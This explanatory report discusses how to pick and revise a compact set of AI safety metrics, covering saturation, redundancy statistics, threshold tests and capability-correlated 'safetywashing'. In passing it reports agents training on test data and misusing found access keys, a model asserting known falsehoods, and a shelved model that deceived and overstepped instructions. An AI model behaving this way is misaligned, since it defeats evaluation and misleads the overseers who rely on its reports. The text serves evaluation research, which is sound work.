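# Choosing and revising a small, stable set of AI safety metrics

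## Safety evaluation suites and why they keep growing

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tests whether and how the model could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common methods in its *Issue Brief* on testing before release. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model to find flaws. In benchmark evaluation, every model gets the same tasks under the same scoring rule, so that others can repeat the test and compare models over time. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a safety benchmark as a standardized test of a system's "propensity to exhibit unsafe behavior".

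A benchmark consists of items (individual questions or tasks) and a rule for scoring the answers. A metric is one number that an evaluator reports about a model, usually its score on one benchmark. A suite is all the metrics the evaluator runs or could run.

Safety evaluation suites often include four kinds of item, illustrated here with invented examples. To test whether a model refuses harmful requests, an evaluator might ask it for instructions for forging a prescription; the model passes by declining. To test whether it answers harmless requests, the evaluator might ask how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The word "kill" might prompt the model to refuse, in which case it fails. A truthfulness item could ask whether sugar makes children hyperactive, which many people believe but controlled trials do not support. Testing for deception during a task takes more work. The evaluator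 might set up a program with one check that cannot pass, then tell the model to repair the program and report whether all the checks now pass. The score depends on whether the model admits in its final report that one check still fails.

Suites of such tests have become large. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts 40 language benchmarks in the release report for the model Qwen3.5 and 43 in Kimi K2.5's. Most of those measure capability, such as coding or mathematics, but *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a five-page contents list. Its basic test of harmful requests alone covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, which could produce 112 separate scores.

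### Why tests arrive and do not leave

The best reason for adding a test is that models fail in new ways. Once models began to work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools, they could cheat in ways that no list of harmful questions would catch. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents had to improve another model. Some trained it on the test data or misused access keys they had found. Anthropic's card introduces a test of influence operations in which simulated users hide a manipulation campaign inside ordinary tasks like debugging code or sorting posts.

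Old tests also stop distinguishing between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level yet reached and so close together that the differences could be noise. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary with a new sample of test items. The index equals 1 when the top five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, meaning a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

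Saturation is common, but the figure of "about half" is rough because the count of 29 depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n items, so that very large tests don't dominate. A 1,000-item test therefore counts as about 32 items and gets an error bar more than five times as wide as the textbook formula would give, which makes the test look more saturated. With the textbook formula, the benchmarks stay in much the same order, but only 18% stay in the same band of the index.

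The evidence that scores crowd near the top comes mainly from capability tests, but Anthropic's safety results show the same pattern. On sensitive but harmless requests, with no extra instructions to the model, the five Claude models in the comparison refused between 0% and 0.59% of the time. On single harmful requests about child safety, they all scored between 99.9% and 100%. These results leave little room to measure improvement. Alongside these tests, Anthropic reports results from longer conversations in which a simulated user steers towards harm. Scores for suicide and self-harm there ranged from 54% to 69%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the margins of error are up to 14 points either way, so this harder test does not separate the models well either.

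Tests also become less useful when their items leak into training data. Developers train models on text from the public web, which includes published benchmarks and their answers. One benchmark developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed considers a prompt valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and gives each new dataset an estimated expiry date. Keeping the items private may not solve the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks just as saturated as public ones, though only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to settle the matter.

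Worn-out tests stay in use because people have little incentive to retire them. Researchers who create a benchmark can publish a paper about it and, if it catches on, collect citations. AdvBench, an early collection of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 by Solanke's count. Retiring a benchmark brings little reward. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that developers have little reason to drop a test on which their models look good, that changing benchmarks breaks the continuity of leaderboards and undercuts earlier claims, and that benchmark authors protect their own past work. No regulator requires anyone to check whether an old benchmark is still valid. The paper proposes that an authority such as the EU's AI Office publish lists of benchmarks that evaluators should stop using.

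San Joaquin and colleagues base their argument on the literature, and there is little direct evidence on motives. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, recruited through their own networks and social media. Only one updated a benchmark regularly; the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of the four had intended to, but never learned whether anyone was using the benchmark. Solanke's catalogue suggests the same pattern on a larger scale, since 137 of the 195 benchmarks have stale code repositories.

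The catalogue also shows that the number of new safety benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. The total keeps growing because almost no benchmarks are retired. A developer's own suite doesn't have to grow in the same way, since tests do get removed where one organisation owns the suite and has to keep using it. Industry developers interviewed by Li and colleagues said they judge deployed systems with internal tests that change constantly, and Anthropic's influence-operations test replaced an older test and took over its subjects.

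### What accumulation costs, and what it buys

Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate that evaluations after a release can cost up to thousands of dollars and take several days, and developers run the same benchmarks many times before that to compare versions of a model. Tests of agents are especially expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $500 per model per benchmark, and that one run of a single model on the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829. These are capability tests, but a safety test in which the model works through a long task uses computing power in the same way. A refusal test made up of one-line harmful requests is cheap by comparison, so cost is a poor reason to drop one, though it is a good reason to be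 selective about agent tests.

Refusal tests cause a different problem, double counting. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. Five of the eight test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and one tests truthfulness. Averaging the eight scores therefore gives refusal five times the weight of truthfulness, even if no one intended that.

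Adding tests also makes misleading results more likely. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of indicating that a model has become less safe when nothing has changed. If the errors of different tests are independent, which is roughly right when the tests share no items, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five tests and 87% with 40. Chance can also favor a developer's own model. If two models are equally safe and each of 40 tests has a 2.5% chance of showing a clear win for the developer's model by luck, the chance of at least one such win is 64%, and the developer can publicize that result alone.

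Safety scores can also look comparable when they are not. Solanke found three benchmarks that each report a "safety score". In one it means that the model leaked no forbidden information, in another it averages several aspects of safety for a particular user, and in the third it is a weighted score for medical safety. Scores published at different times can also be hard to compare. Anthropic warns beneath its tables that the figures for earlier models differ from those in earlier system cards because of "routine evaluation updates". A reader comparing an old card with a new one therefore cannot tell how much of a difference comes from the model and how much from the test.

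One strong argument for keeping every test, however, is that a failure nobody measures goes unseen. This is already a concern with existing benchmarks, since 81% of the safety benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) test only for known, predefined risks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who want evaluators to run fewer tests, concede that a benchmark with a predictable score can still show exactly where a model fails.

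Anthropic's results give the argument some support. Fable 5.1 handled 94.7% of single harmful requests safely, compared with 96.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of this small drop came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse and then give related practical detail. The overall score alone would not have shown this. The model also almost never refused harmless requests, but tests of refusals alone would not have shown that it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

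Both cases support using varied tests. A single honesty test caught the dishonesty, which a sixth refusal test would have missed if it ranked models just as the other five do. The argument for keeping every test is therefore much weaker for near-copies than for tests that measure something the others miss. Telling the two apart requires comparing their scores.

### Reading a table of scores

Such a comparison uses a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per metric. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built one from public sources, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of its cells contain a score, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark.

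Correlation measures how models' scores on two tests move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. At −1, they lie exactly on a falling one, so the best models on one test are the worst on the other. At 0, the scores have no straight-line relation. Two tests may correlate highly because they measure the same trait, or because both track something else, such as general capability, as many safety benchmarks do. The correlation alone does not show which explanation is right. It also depends on which models are in the table, so a different set can give a different number.

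R-squared measures how well one or more columns predict another:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average score)

R² is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they do no better than guessing the average for every model. When a straight line predicts one metric from another, R² is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.81 and one of 0.3 gives 0.09.

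These figures overstate the prediction's accuracy when computed on the same models used to fit it, because the fit has adapted to the quirks of those models. To avoid this, evaluators can set some models or scores aside, fit the prediction on the rest, and check it on the held-out data. R² on held-out data can fall below 0, which means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

### An invented suite of five metrics

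The later arithmetic uses a small hypothetical suite with two tests of refusing harmful requests (H1 and H2), one of answering harmless requests (O), one of truthfulness (T) and one of not deceiving during a task (D). Higher scores are better on all five. The correlations below are invented.

| | H1 | H2 | O | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | 1 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **H2** | 0.9 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
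| **O** | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **D** | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Part of the table resembles real data. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily models refused. The study didn't test deception during a task, so it doesn't support the table's numbers for D.

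H1 alone predicts H2 with an R² of 0.81. It predicts O with an R² of 0.49 even though the two are negatively correlated, because R² does not depend on the correlation's sign. It explains only 9% of the variation in D and none in T.

The table also shows how double counting can affect an overall score. Scaling the five metrics to vary equally across models and averaging them gives a safety score that has a correlation of about −0.25 with O. Models that are better at answering harmless requests tend to get a lower overall score, even though O counts in their favour, because they tend to do worse on two refusal tests. Without H2, the correlation is slightly positive, about 0.05.

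## What a small set is for and what it must always contain

An evaluator has to decide what a set of metrics is for before comparing scores. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) gives the reason: the purpose affects every later choice, from which benchmarks to run to how to report the results. The network wrote its guidance mainly for capability tests and left out refusal tests, but this advice also applies to safety metrics because it does not depend on what the tests measure.

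### Three purposes

Evaluators mostly use safety metrics to track progress across models, to compare training methods or to decide whether to release a model.

An evaluator tracking progress wants to know whether models from many developers are getting safer over the years. The metrics need to leave room for improvement and stay the same long enough to show a trend. They should also cover different traits without double counting. This evaluator might keep H1, O, T and D from the invented suite and drop H2, which H1 already predicts well.

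A researcher comparing training methods might want H2 back in the set. If a new method trains a model on requests that resemble those in H1, the H1 score will probably rise, and H2 can help show whether the model also refuses harmful requests that look different. H2 correlates closely with H1 across different models, but that may not hold among versions of one model that differ only in their training. The researcher also needs O, to catch a method that makes the model refuse more of everything, and tests cheap enough to run on dozens of versions.

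A release decision depends more on whether a model is safe enough than on how it ranks against others. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing at two stages. Before adding safeguards, developers use the best available prompts, tools and further training to find the most harm the model could do, so they can decide what safeguards it needs. After adding them, developers test what users can still get out of the model, and repeat the tests if they change the safeguards, train the model further or give it a new tool. A release set might therefore contain one result from each stage on how much the model can help someone make a pathogen. Neither result would show whether this year's models are more truthful than last year's.

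Some release questions need something other than a benchmark. The US standards agency NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. For example, to find out whether a model makes people better at dangerous laboratory work, researchers can run an uplift study, in which one group uses the model and another has only web search. The difference between the groups' results is still a single number, so it can be included in the core set.

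### Threshold tests

A threshold test is one that an evaluator keeps because failing it triggers a decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tied decisions to results in this way. If a model reached a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI would not deploy it until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would require safeguards even during development.

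Poor safety results can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its instructions while pursuing a task. In the invented suite, only D tests for this kind of behavior.

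Education researchers faced a similar question decades ago, when schools began using tests to decide whether a pupil had mastered a topic and could move on. The testing organisation ACT considered comparisons between individuals largely irrelevant to such tests. A test of this kind can still work when a whole class passes. Some researchers concluded that a test against a fixed standard needs no variance, or spread, in its scores. In *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Woodson objected that they were judging the tests by statistics from one sample.

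If every model in a score matrix passes a test, the models may all be safe, or the test may be unable to catch a dangerous one. An evaluator can check whether the test would catch one by running it on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. A threshold test can be useful even if the models' scores don't vary, but only if a dangerous model could fail it.

### One failure among 40 models

Statistical selection uses only the models in the table, so it tends to undervalue threshold tests. Suppose 40 models take a test of refusing to help with biological weapons. Of these, 39 score 100% and one scores 90%, because it gave usable help on a tenth of the requests. The variance of the scores is

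(1/40) × (39/40) × 10² ≈ 2.4 squared percentage points.

If we add this test to the invented suite, and each of the other five metrics has a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100), the six variances sum to 502.4. The new test contributes 2.4 of that, or about 0.5%.

The test is also a poor predictor of the other metrics. With one failure among 40 models, its R² for another metric is z²/39, where z is how many standard deviations the failing model is from the average on that metric. If the failing model is one standard deviation from the average, R² is about 0.026. If that holds for all five metrics, the new test explains about 3% of the suite's total variance, while H1 explains about 48%. A method that picks metrics to explain the most variance would leave out the only test showing that a model helps people build biological weapons.

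Scaling the metrics to equal variance does not solve the problem. The single failure then carries as much weight as all the variation in H1, so a selection method might keep the test, but only because of one model. Without that failure, the result would be 40 passes out of 40, which is what everyone hopes for on a test like this. But the test would then have no variance, so its correlation with any other metric would be undefined (0 ÷ 0), and correlations couldn't be used to justify keeping it.

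### Whether a score measures what its name says

A threshold test is worth keeping only if it measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its name says. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks measure capability, but there is little reason to expect safety benchmarks to do better, since Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often target concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

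Several kinds of evidence can support a benchmark's construct validity: its items cover the whole subject, its scores correlate with other tests of the same trait and much less with tests of different traits, and its scores predict how models behave in real use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of its subject.

HarmBench, one of the refusal tests mentioned earlier, shows how a familiar score can mix different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Some items make a harmful request directly, some place it in a longer scenario, and some ask for copyrighted text. If one tendency to refuse explained all the answers, a single trait per model, together with the properties of each item,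 should predict which items the model passes.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best single-trait version gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72% (converted from their error measure), and using a separate trait for each type of item raised this to 77%. The copyright trait correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two, which correlated at 0.79 with each other. This makes sense, because whether a model can reproduce a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. After the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct requests from longer scenarios raised the typical probability by only about one percentage point.

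Mixing different types of items can also distort comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal level, 13 items showed a difference between the companies. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of item, only one item did. The matching may have hidden some real differences because it used the same items the researchers were checking.

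HarmBench's close correlation with SORRY-Bench therefore doesn't show that either test measures a single trait. An evaluator who wants to measure refusal would do better to report HarmBench without its copyright items.

### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues looked for weaknesses of this kind across safety benchmarks. They searched machine learning, language processing and fairness conferences, as well as preprints, for papers that mentioned benchmarks alongside terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". After filtering the results by hand, they classified the benchmarks in batches. By the 160th benchmark, they had stopped finding new patterns in each new batch of 10 to 15, and they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each classification.

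This works well for finding the range of weaknesses but less well for estimating how common each one is, because the 210 are not a random sample. The percentages also depend on a broad definition of safety that includes fairness and privacy.

Besides the focus on known risks, the main finding about risk was that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which count an insult and a working bomb recipe as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. Most (68%) test only single exchanges, although many harms develop over a conversation, and only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

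Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an observed rate rather than a probability of harm, unless someone has calibrated it against real use. They also want benchmark developers to report uncertainty, justify their severity scales and add a safety margin when drawing conclusions about deployment.

One of their examples shows how much calibration can matter. On the benchmark AIR 2024, GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse 32% of requests involving violence or extremism and 35% of those involving sexual content. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, violence or extremism accounts for 0.8% of queries and sexual content for 5.9%. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives an estimate that failures involving violence or extremism would make up 0.25% of all queries and those involving sexual content 2.1%, about eight times as many. The estimates are rough, because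 real requests differ from benchmark prompts. Weighting by frequency alone would also favour tests of common, minor harms, so Yu and colleagues propose multiplying by severity as well. Severity is nearly the whole reason to include a threshold test on biological weapons.

On measurement, they recommend defining each harm and saying whose judgement the definition reflects, recording the exact versions of the model, prompts and scorer, drawing test material from real use, and revising benchmarks with the people the harms affect.

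They turn all this into a 37-item checklist. AIR 2024, which they praise for documenting its coverage, fully meets only seven items and partly meets another 15. The checklist is useful for designing a benchmark, but using it as an entry requirement for a core set would exclude almost every benchmark.

### An admission checklist

A shorter list of five questions is more practical for deciding whether a metric can enter the core set:

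1. What harm is the metric about? "Safety" is too vague, while "instructions that help a novice to make a nerve agent" is specific enough. OpenAI (2026) lists cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks it assesses, and each of these would still need narrowing down.
2. Why should a better score mean less of that harm? The best answer is evidence from real use. After incidents with a long-running model that it was using internally, OpenAI built tests from the failures and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. For harms too severe to wait for, the link has to rest on expert argument about how the harm would come about.
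3. Is the score repeatable? Running the test again on the same model, with reworded prompts and new random seeds, should change the score by less than the differences that matter.
4. Is there room below the ceiling? In HELM Safety, three of the four refusal tests that Stewart and colleagues considered had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, with almost every model passing almost every item. A threshold test can be exempt if a deliberately unsafe model fails it.
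5. How often is the scorer wrong? The International Network advises checking automated scorers against human judgements on a representative sample. The evaluator should count false alarms and missed failures separately, because they push the score in opposite directions.

### How many items a test needs

A test with too few items can't give a repeatable score when failures are rare. Suppose one model fails on 1% of requests and another on 3%. If each answers 100 items, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one about 22% of the time.

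To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each model must answer roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765 items.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The formula treats the two models' results as independent. If both models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer items are needed.

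Scoring errors raise the number of items needed. When failures are rare, even a scorer that seldom raises false alarms can flag more safe answers than real failures. If the scorer catches 90% of real failures but also marks 2% of safe answers as failures, the two models appear to fail 2.9% and 4.6% of the time, and telling them apart takes about 1,830 items.

For a threshold test, the evaluator may instead want to know which failure rates a perfect score rules out. A model with a 1% failure rate passes all n independent items with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 items. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same 95% confidence takes 2,995 items. HarmBench has 56 items on chemical and biological harm, so a model could pass them all and still have a failure rate of about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the items are a random sample of the requests that matter,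 so 300 rewordings of one request would be much weaker evidence.

### Mandatory metrics first, then data

These considerations suggest that the evaluator first write down the purpose and size of the core set, then fill some of its places with mandatory metrics chosen by argument. These are the metrics a decision depends on, such as threshold tests, and tests of severe harms that nothing else in the suite would reveal. Each must pass the checklist and have a written reason that names the harm and the decision.

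After fixing the mandatory metrics, the evaluator uses the data to choose among the remaining candidates, with a selection algorithm that accepts mandatory members. Suppose a core set drawn from the invented suite and the biological weapons test has four places. If the evaluator makes that test and D mandatory, the algorithm fills the other two places from H1, H2, O and T. It should account for what the mandatory metrics already predict, so that it doesn't fill a place with something they cover.

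One objection to mandatory lists is that they grow too. Every harm has people who care about it, and nobody wants to have removed a test shortly before the failure it would have caught. New laws can also add requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers risks that California and the EU define, and the company expects to update it as those rules change.

Evaluators can limit this growth by fixing the number of mandatory tests in advance. A new test then has to replace an old one, and evaluators can use the written reasons to compare the two. They can still run the replaced test as part of the wider suite. The limit can be wrong. For example, two tests are too few if the law requires evidence on four separate risks, and in that case evaluators should raise the limit openly and explain why.

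A fixed limit also leaves open who should write the list. Jackson argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product. The same concern applies if a developer chooses its own mandatory tests, since it could pick ones that its models already pass. If the developer published the reasons for its choice, outsiders could at least see which harms it left out and challenge the choice.

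## Measuring how much safety metrics overlap

Once the mandatory metrics are chosen, an evaluator needs to know how much the other candidates overlap. A metric is redundant to the extent that the other metrics predict its scores. An evaluator can measure redundancy by comparing metrics in pairs or by predicting each metric from all the others, and can also estimate how many separate traits a whole suite measures. All of these results can be badly misleading when there are few models or the scores are noisy.

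### Comparing metrics in pairs

The simplest measure is Spearman's rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the models on each metric and correlates the ranks instead of the scores. Without ties, this equals

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n),

where n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one refusal test and 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 on another, the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

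Rank correlation helps when one test is harder than the other. The hard test may spread out the best models while the easy one bunches them near 100%, which lowers the ordinary correlation even if both tests put the models in the same order. But ranks treat a gap of 0.1 points the same as a gap of 10. When models score within a tenth of a point of each other, as the Claude models did on child-safety requests, their order is mostly luck, so two tests with scores this close could measure the same thing and have no rank correlation.

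*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, as an example of high correlation, at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks in the study correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and the paper calls any correlation below 0.4 low.

For each benchmark in their large public score matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data, 127 had a strongest correlation of 0.85 or above in size, and the median was 0.97. The lowest was 0.62, for the Safety metric in the OLMES test collection. A straight-line prediction of that metric from its closest match would have an R² of about 0.39.

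The matrix consists mostly of capability benchmarks, so it had few tests similar to the safety metric, whose best neighbour was HumanEval, a coding test. HarmBench might look just as unusual in a table with no other refusal tests, so this result doesn't mean that safety metrics in general are hard to predict.

The median of 0.97 also needs caution because many pairs of benchmarks have only 5 to 12 models in common. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accepted any pair with at least five. If a benchmark were compared with 131 unrelated ones, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.97 by chance with five shared models, and about 0.75 with 12. In one example Zeng and Papailiopoulos give, a test of professional work and a test of web search correlate at 0.99 across five frontier models, probably because the strongest model overall tends to come first on both.

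Evaluators should report every correlation with a confidence interval and how many models were scored on both metrics. For a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99 with five models and from 0.83 to 0.94 with 50.

### Predicting one metric from all the others

Comparing metrics two at a time can miss overlap that is spread across several of them. In the invented suite, T is the best single predictor of D and explains 16% of its variation. The other four metrics together explain 26%, because the refusal tests provide some information about D that T does not.

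| Metric | Best single predictor | R² from that predictor | R² from all four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | H2 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| **H2** | H1 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| **O** | H1 or H2 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| **T** | D | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| **D** | T | 0.16 | 0.26 |

H1 and H2 each look redundant only because the other is included. Without H2, the R² for H1 falls from 0.82 to 0.52, so an evaluator can't treat the last column as a list of metrics to drop together.

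With real data, the evaluator should check the predictions on held-out models. A common way to do this is to leave out one model, fit a regression on the rest, predict the left-out model's score, and repeat for every model. The evaluator then computes the leave-one-model-out R² from the prediction errors.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) uses the scores of 51 models on 12 "physical AI" benchmarks, which test skills a robot would need, such as judging where objects are in a scene. It predicts the scores on each benchmark from those on the other 11 with ridge regression, which shrinks the weights on the predictors to limit overfitting. The R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.73, with a median of 0.47, so the other benchmarks predicted a little under half of the variation in a typical one. These are capability tests, but the method requires only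 a table of scores and works the same way for safety metrics.

Measured overlap can be much lower when a regression is tested on models left out of the fit. When Navasardyan and Davtyan fitted an ordinary regression to 27 models and checked it on the same models, the other 11 benchmarks explained 90% of the variation in scores on CV-Bench, a test of basic visual skills. The figure was 61% for a ridge regression on more models, with each model's score predicted from a fit to the others. Overfitting can easily produce a gap of this size, since 11 columns of random numbers would on average explain 11/26, or 42%, of the variation among 27 models.

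Even the leave-one-model-out figure can be too high when the models are related. Nine of the 51 models are further-trained versions of Qwen models that are also in the table. A model's score is easier to predict when the regression was fitted to data from a closely related model, so a stricter check would leave out a whole family at a time.

A low R² can mislead in the opposite direction, because noise in a metric can look like unique information. Suppose that models' true failure rates on harmful requests average 4%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On a 100-item test, the random choice of items adds an error of almost the same size. About half of the variation in scores is noise, so two tests of the same trait with different items would correlate at only about 0.51. With 1,000 items each, they would correlate at 0.91.

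Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise may explain why some of their benchmarks were hard to predict, and say that finding out would take repeated runs with different prompts and random seeds. A faster first check is to split a test's items into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If the correlation between the halves is very low, a low correlation with other tests isn't evidence that the test measures something new.

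### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a single number for the overlap in a whole suite. Effective dimensionality (ED) describes how many independent directions the models' scores vary in. The evaluator first subtracts each metric's average and, if the metrics have different scales, divides by the standard deviation. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then splits the table into uncorrelated patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, σ, and σ² is proportional to the amount of variation that the pattern accounts for. The formula is

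ED = (sum of σ²)² ÷ (sum of σ⁴).

If one pattern accounts for all the variation, ED is 1. If k patterns share it equally, ED is k.

For H1 and H2, which correlate at 0.9, one pattern is the models' average on the two tests and the other is the difference between the tests. Their σ² values are in the ratio 1.9 to 0.1, so

ED = (1.9 + 0.1)² ÷ (1.9² + 0.1²) = 4 ÷ 3.62 ≈ 1.1.

The second test therefore adds little.

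When all metrics have the same variance, ED equals the square of the number of metrics divided by the sum of every squared correlation in the table, including the 1s on the diagonal. For the five invented metrics, this gives 25 ÷ 9.34 ≈ 2.7. Removing T lowers ED to 2.0. Removing H2 raises it to 2.9, even though dropping a test cannot add information, because the remaining variation is spread more evenly. ED therefore reflects how evenly variation is spread across dimensions as well as how many dimensions there are.

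Sha and Zhao applied the measure to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six capability benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, ED was only 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, changed ED by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

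An ED value is hard to interpret on its own. Random scores for T tests and N models give an ED of about TN ÷ (T + N), so 40 unrelated metrics and 24 models would produce about 15, not 40. Noise can also inflate ED. BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark with 1,140 tasks, had an ED of 29 when Sha and Zhao treated each task as a separate test. Only eight of the patterns in its scores were stronger than those in shuffled data, and at most two or three reappeared reliably when the researchers split the models into halves. They used pass/fail data, which roughly doubles ED compared with a version of the measure that corrects for this effect.

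ED also depends on which models are evaluated. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. Because the formula squares every correlation, a correlation of −0.7 lowers ED as much as one of 0.7, so ED does not distinguish metrics that trade off from metrics that duplicate each other. It is most useful for comparing versions of one suite on the same models.

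### Safety scores that follow capability

Metrics can overlap because they reflect the same factor, an unobserved trait that researchers infer from scores that rise and fall together. For safety metrics, general capability is an obvious candidate. A model that understands questions better may score higher on a safety test even if no one has worked on its safety.

Ren and colleagues checked for this in 2024. They scored the capabilities of models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After scaling the benchmarks to equal variance, they used the weighted combination that varied most across models, known as the first principal component, as the capability score. It captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

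Scores on two benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment rose closely with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.62. Both correlated about as strongly with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

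The results varied across safety benchmarks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) notes that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, also tended to rise with capability in that study. More capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games.

One objection is that such correlations depend on the models sampled. Ren and colleagues included models with half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Across such a wide range, differences in capability can outweigh all other differences, and the correlation might be much weaker among models of similar ability. The study partly addresses this objection by using varied model families and repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. The results were broadly similar, though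 the figure for MT-Bench fell to 0.64. These checks don't resolve the problem of the wide range, and all the models are now old, so evaluators should recompute the correlations before relying on them.

A safety metric that correlates with capability can still be worth keeping, because users benefit from truthful answers whether they come from safety training or from better general knowledge. But a rising score on such a metric is weak evidence that safety work succeeded, so an evaluator who tracks safety progress should publish each metric's correlation with capability beside its scores. A low correlation doesn't prove that a metric is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

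### Three factors or one

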